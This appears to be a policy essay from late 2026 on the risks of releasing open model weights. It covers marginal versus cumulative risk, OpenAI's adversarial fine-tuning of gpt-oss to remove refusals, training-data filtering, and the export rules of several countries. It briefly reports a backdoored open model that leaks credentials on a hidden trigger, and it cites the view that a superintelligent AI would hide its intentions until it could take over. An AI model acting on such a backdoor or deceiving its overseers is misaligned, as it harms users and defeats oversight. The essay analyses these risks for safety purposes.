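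Testing whether a model can explain how to grow a virus is only a small part of assessing the marginal risk of releasing its weights. Assessors also need to know whether a textbook explains it equally well and whether DNA suppliers would refuse the attacker's order. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had looked at different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement between them. They thought the research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still complained that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what already exists.

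Whether releasing a model's weights appears to add risk can depend on which existing model it is compared with. A closed model that already helps attackers is a weaker reason to release weights than an equally capable open model, because the closed model's developer can still improve its safeguards or ban those customers. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date as people modify the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a new comparison. For an open model, a new comparison could warn defenders and inform the next release, but it could not undo the first release.

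### Small steps to a large risk

A more basic objection is that several releases that each add little risk can together create a great danger. Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and each new open model makes success 10 per cent more likely than the previous one did. After 25 releases, the attack succeeds about once in 92 attempts, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little.

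OpenAI's researchers raised this problem when they tested gpt-oss, and said developers should consider total risk as well as marginal risk. If the limit on total risk were, for instance, one success in 200 attempts, the seventeenth release in this example would exceed it. Its developer could fairly object that withholding the model achieves very little, because people already have copies of the sixteenth, which is nearly as dangerous.

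The developer would be right about its own decision, but the limit would also prevent the eighteenth release and all later ones, though only if other developers observed it too. Although marginal risk is a good measure of what one developer can achieve alone, it is therefore a poor basis for a rule that applies to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise asking what decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

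### Two hypothetical models

One model might find and exploit software flaws much better than any open model can, but offer no more biological knowledge than existing ones. Another might be mediocre at programming but able to guide someone through dangerous laboratory work that no other open model can explain.

| Question | Strong at coding, weak at biology | Strong at biology, weak at coding |
|---|---|---|
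| What does it add? | Cheaper and faster break-ins | Better advice on making or altering a dangerous virus |
| Who could defend? | Software makers, then every owner who must install a fix | DNA suppliers before an attack; no single party once a virus is spreading |
| Can they act before the harm? | Websites and browsers, yes; hospital equipment, often not | Some screening, yes; a vaccine for a new virus, no |
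| Is a first failure survivable? | Usually, at some cost | Possibly not |
| What do defenders lose without the weights? | A private tool for finding flaws and investigating attacks | A research tool that many laboratories could use through checked accounts |

Publishing the coding model after a delay seems reasonable. The developer could first give it to the makers of important software, help them fix the worst flaws, and then release it to the hospitals and small companies that want their own copy. The case for publishing it would be weaker if the model could disable equipment at hundreds of hospitals that had no fix to install, and the developer might then reasonably wait much longer.

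For the biology model, it is better to keep the weights private and offer access to researchers whose identity and institution the developer has checked. This has a real drawback, especially for scientists in countries the developer does not serve. But a vaccine laboratory can usually use a hosted service, because it seldom needs to investigate an intrusion urgently using logs that contain secret credentials.

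The answer changes if an equally capable biology model is already available to download. Withholding a second one would protect very few people, and DNA screening would be a better use of the effort. The answer also changes if the model's advice sounds right but helps little in practice, which the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests was largely true for novices using 2025 models.

Developers can also learn much more easily from a mistake with the coding model than from one with the biology model. If publishing the coding model leads to more break-ins, insurers and security companies will probably notice within months, and other developers can then be more careful. Suppose that publishing the biology model adds one chance in 10,000 each year of an outbreak that kills a million people. That is an expected loss of 100 lives a year, but in nearly every year nobody would die. After ten years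 without an outbreak, developers still could not distinguish this risk from zero. Even if the yearly risk were one in 100, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no outbreak in ten years.

Real models are rarely so much stronger in one subject than the other, because better general reasoning helps with both. A developer whose model is strong at both has to base the release decision on the model's biology capabilities, unless it can remove the dangerous ones before release.

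### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the worst someone might do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually test how often the released version refuses harmful requests, while a determined attacker would change the model first. They therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts and computing time worth at least a million dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch.

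The modified model almost never refused and kept its general abilities. It improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it answered questions that the original would not. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and on that one it was one point ahead. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek that could search the web.

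Hacking skills hardly improved. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The modified model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, and rarely because it lacked specialist knowledge. A better general-purpose model would make fewer of these mistakes even if nobody had trained it to hack. Newer models took over networks in AISI's tests in 2026, which is consistent with this.

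Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss's weights might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, and nothing significant in hacking. Their comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of it, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

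In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured its model against a shifting baseline and its own internal standards, with no external oversight. Outsiders helped with the testing, but OpenAI made the decision to release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A careful developer would therefore have achieved little by holding back its model, which is a good argument for common standards.

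Even excellent tests leave some doubt. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic gave a similar warning about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, saying that it might soon be impossible to rule out the next level of dangerous capability. Zhang wants developers to state in advance what skills, money, organisation and time they assume an attacker has, which would at least make clear what a reassuring result covers. A test that assumes a lone novice, for example, is poor evidence of what a state laboratory could do with the model.

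If tests are inconclusive, a developer can accept some doubt about the hypothetical coding model, release it and watch what happens, but doubt about the hypothetical biology model is a reason to wait.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusals are easy to remove from an open model because the model still has the knowledge needed to answer. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this safeguard resists later tampering. An attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more skill than downloading a copy whose refusals someone else has removed.

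The method suits biology better than coding. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is a small and fairly distinct part of biology, and a model can help a doctor or a chemistry student without it. Hacking depends much more on general skills, such as reading code, spotting mistakes and persisting with a long task. Removing those skills would make the model bad at programming. It would also make the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix takes the same ability as finding one to exploit.

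Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability fit this pattern, since by the company's own figures the model kept most of it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing such abilities was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

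Filtering has to be thorough even in biology. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to be worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same cuts, but it was not. Halving the text on a subject probably leaves many explanations of the same facts, so this result does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who aimed to keep the dangerous knowledge out altogether.

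Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. A capable model that never saw a dangerous paper in training may still explain it if an attacker supplies the paper or lets the model search the web. Filtering therefore gives more protection against a novice who doesn't know what to look for than against a virologist who has the relevant papers.

### Competing policies

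Some people don't want governments to restrict the release of model weights. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argued in November 2026 that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that restricting them currently poses a greater risk, to innovation and liberty. It accepts that AI raises valid questions about computer security but thinks they concern AI in general. This position is reasonable for the many models that add little to any threat, but much less convincing for the hypothetical biology model, because the developer of a closed version could still cut off a dangerous user.

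Amodei would instead require capability tests for both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues favour a staged approach, in which more capable models must meet stricter conditions before release. In high-stakes fields, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. That would suit a hospital network that needs a private copy of a strong coding model, but a leak from any approved user could make the weights public.

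Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal-risk framework, would place most defences downstream of the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider or a browser has a better chance of detecting fraud, because it can check where the message came from and where its links lead. They would strengthen such defences rather than rely on restricting who can have powerful models, which they think would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

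Downstream defence is the best of these policies against fraud, because attackers already have adequate models and a bank can stop a payment whatever software wrote the message. It still needs someone to pay for it, as the British reimbursement rule shows. It can also work against biological attacks when DNA suppliers check orders. But many other biological defences do not exist yet, and a government that plans to build them over five years may want developers to hold back dangerous weights in the meantime.

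Publishing a model also gives its users some new security work. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published, because somebody may have altered it on the way. Help Net Security describes how researchers altered one of Alibaba's open models so that it handed over a project's credentials whenever a hidden trigger appeared. A well-staffed company can check for such tampering, but a clinic probably needs a supplier to do it, which reduces what the clinic gains from having the weights.

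### Waiting for a first small harm

Scott Alexander thinks it would be a mistake to fight over any of this in advance, because he expects the first harm to prompt action anyway. He argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that early action is worth the political fight only when the first harm would come too late to serve as a warning. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of hacking with open models, and probably not of bioterrorism.

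His argument is partly tactical. The companies that support open weights are powerful and convinced they are right, and he expects that safety advocates who fought them now would use up all their goodwill and lose. He thinks advocates should state their prediction honestly and save their effort for problems that nobody else will solve. He also thinks open models might keep people independent of a few large companies, and that supporters of open models deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

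The strongest objection he raises to his own argument is that a small biological attack may not come early enough to serve as a warning. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

The first reply has some force. Suppose terrorists attempt a biological attack once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to go from making attacks slightly deadlier to making them enormously deadlier. The chance of at least one attempt in those two years is about 33 per cent. If AI makes attempts five times as frequent, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. But an attempt is a useful warning only if it does little damage and investigators discover that AI helped. If the attackers used a downloaded model, there may be no company records of what it did for them.

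Events since August give his second reply mixed support. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Chinese developers have since released models with weaker hacking abilities, and Alibaba published no weights for its latest flagship. But on 24 November a White House official was still describing "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. This suggests that a warning has to be fairly large to change American policy, though it doesn't refute Alexander, who expects much more damage before governments act.

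### American and European rules in December 2026

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. President Trump signed an order in June that lets companies submit their most advanced models for review before release. On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies that the testing would not include open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*.

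Other reports confirm the exemption and suggest that it extends beyond Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as covering open models, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times said in November that open-weight models in general would not go through the tests. The details come from people who spoke anonymously about a private meeting, and the White House did not intend to publish the framework. But several news organisations reported the decision separately, so there is little reason to doubt it.

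*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says American open-weight models are exempt too. Only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go to the government, though an open model that made a breakthrough might face review later. The exemption probably makes little difference to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could have declined a voluntary American test anyway. It matters more for American developers of open models, whose releases benefit most from early testing because they cannot be withdrawn if a later test goes badly.

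CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies in the White House's voluntary AI accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House says these controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The controls would not prevent a criminal from misusing published weights.

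Congress may change the rules in 2027, after Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents. Her version would let states keep their own stricter AI laws. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risks.

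The European Union's AI Act sets documentation, transparency and other requirements for developers of general-purpose models. It exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act therefore allows developers to publish the weights of the largest models but makes doing so more demanding.

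### China's proposed controls

China's government supports open models but also wants control over them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for both open-source development and "security and controllability". On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The consultation closed in mid-November, and the changes were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

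The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any of three criteria: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's best. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and only four had passed the second. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations, above the EU's threshold but well below China's. The third criterion could cover many more models, since ranking in the top ten on a single measure might be enough.

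Publishing the weights would be easier than this suggests. The commerce ministry told Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as the developer files the paperwork. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or foreigners' use of a model through a Chinese company's online service.

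The draft is stricter about hacking. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if it meets certain thresholds. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that can do both and also write ordinary software.

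Part of the policy took effect on 16 October, and exporters must now register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive.
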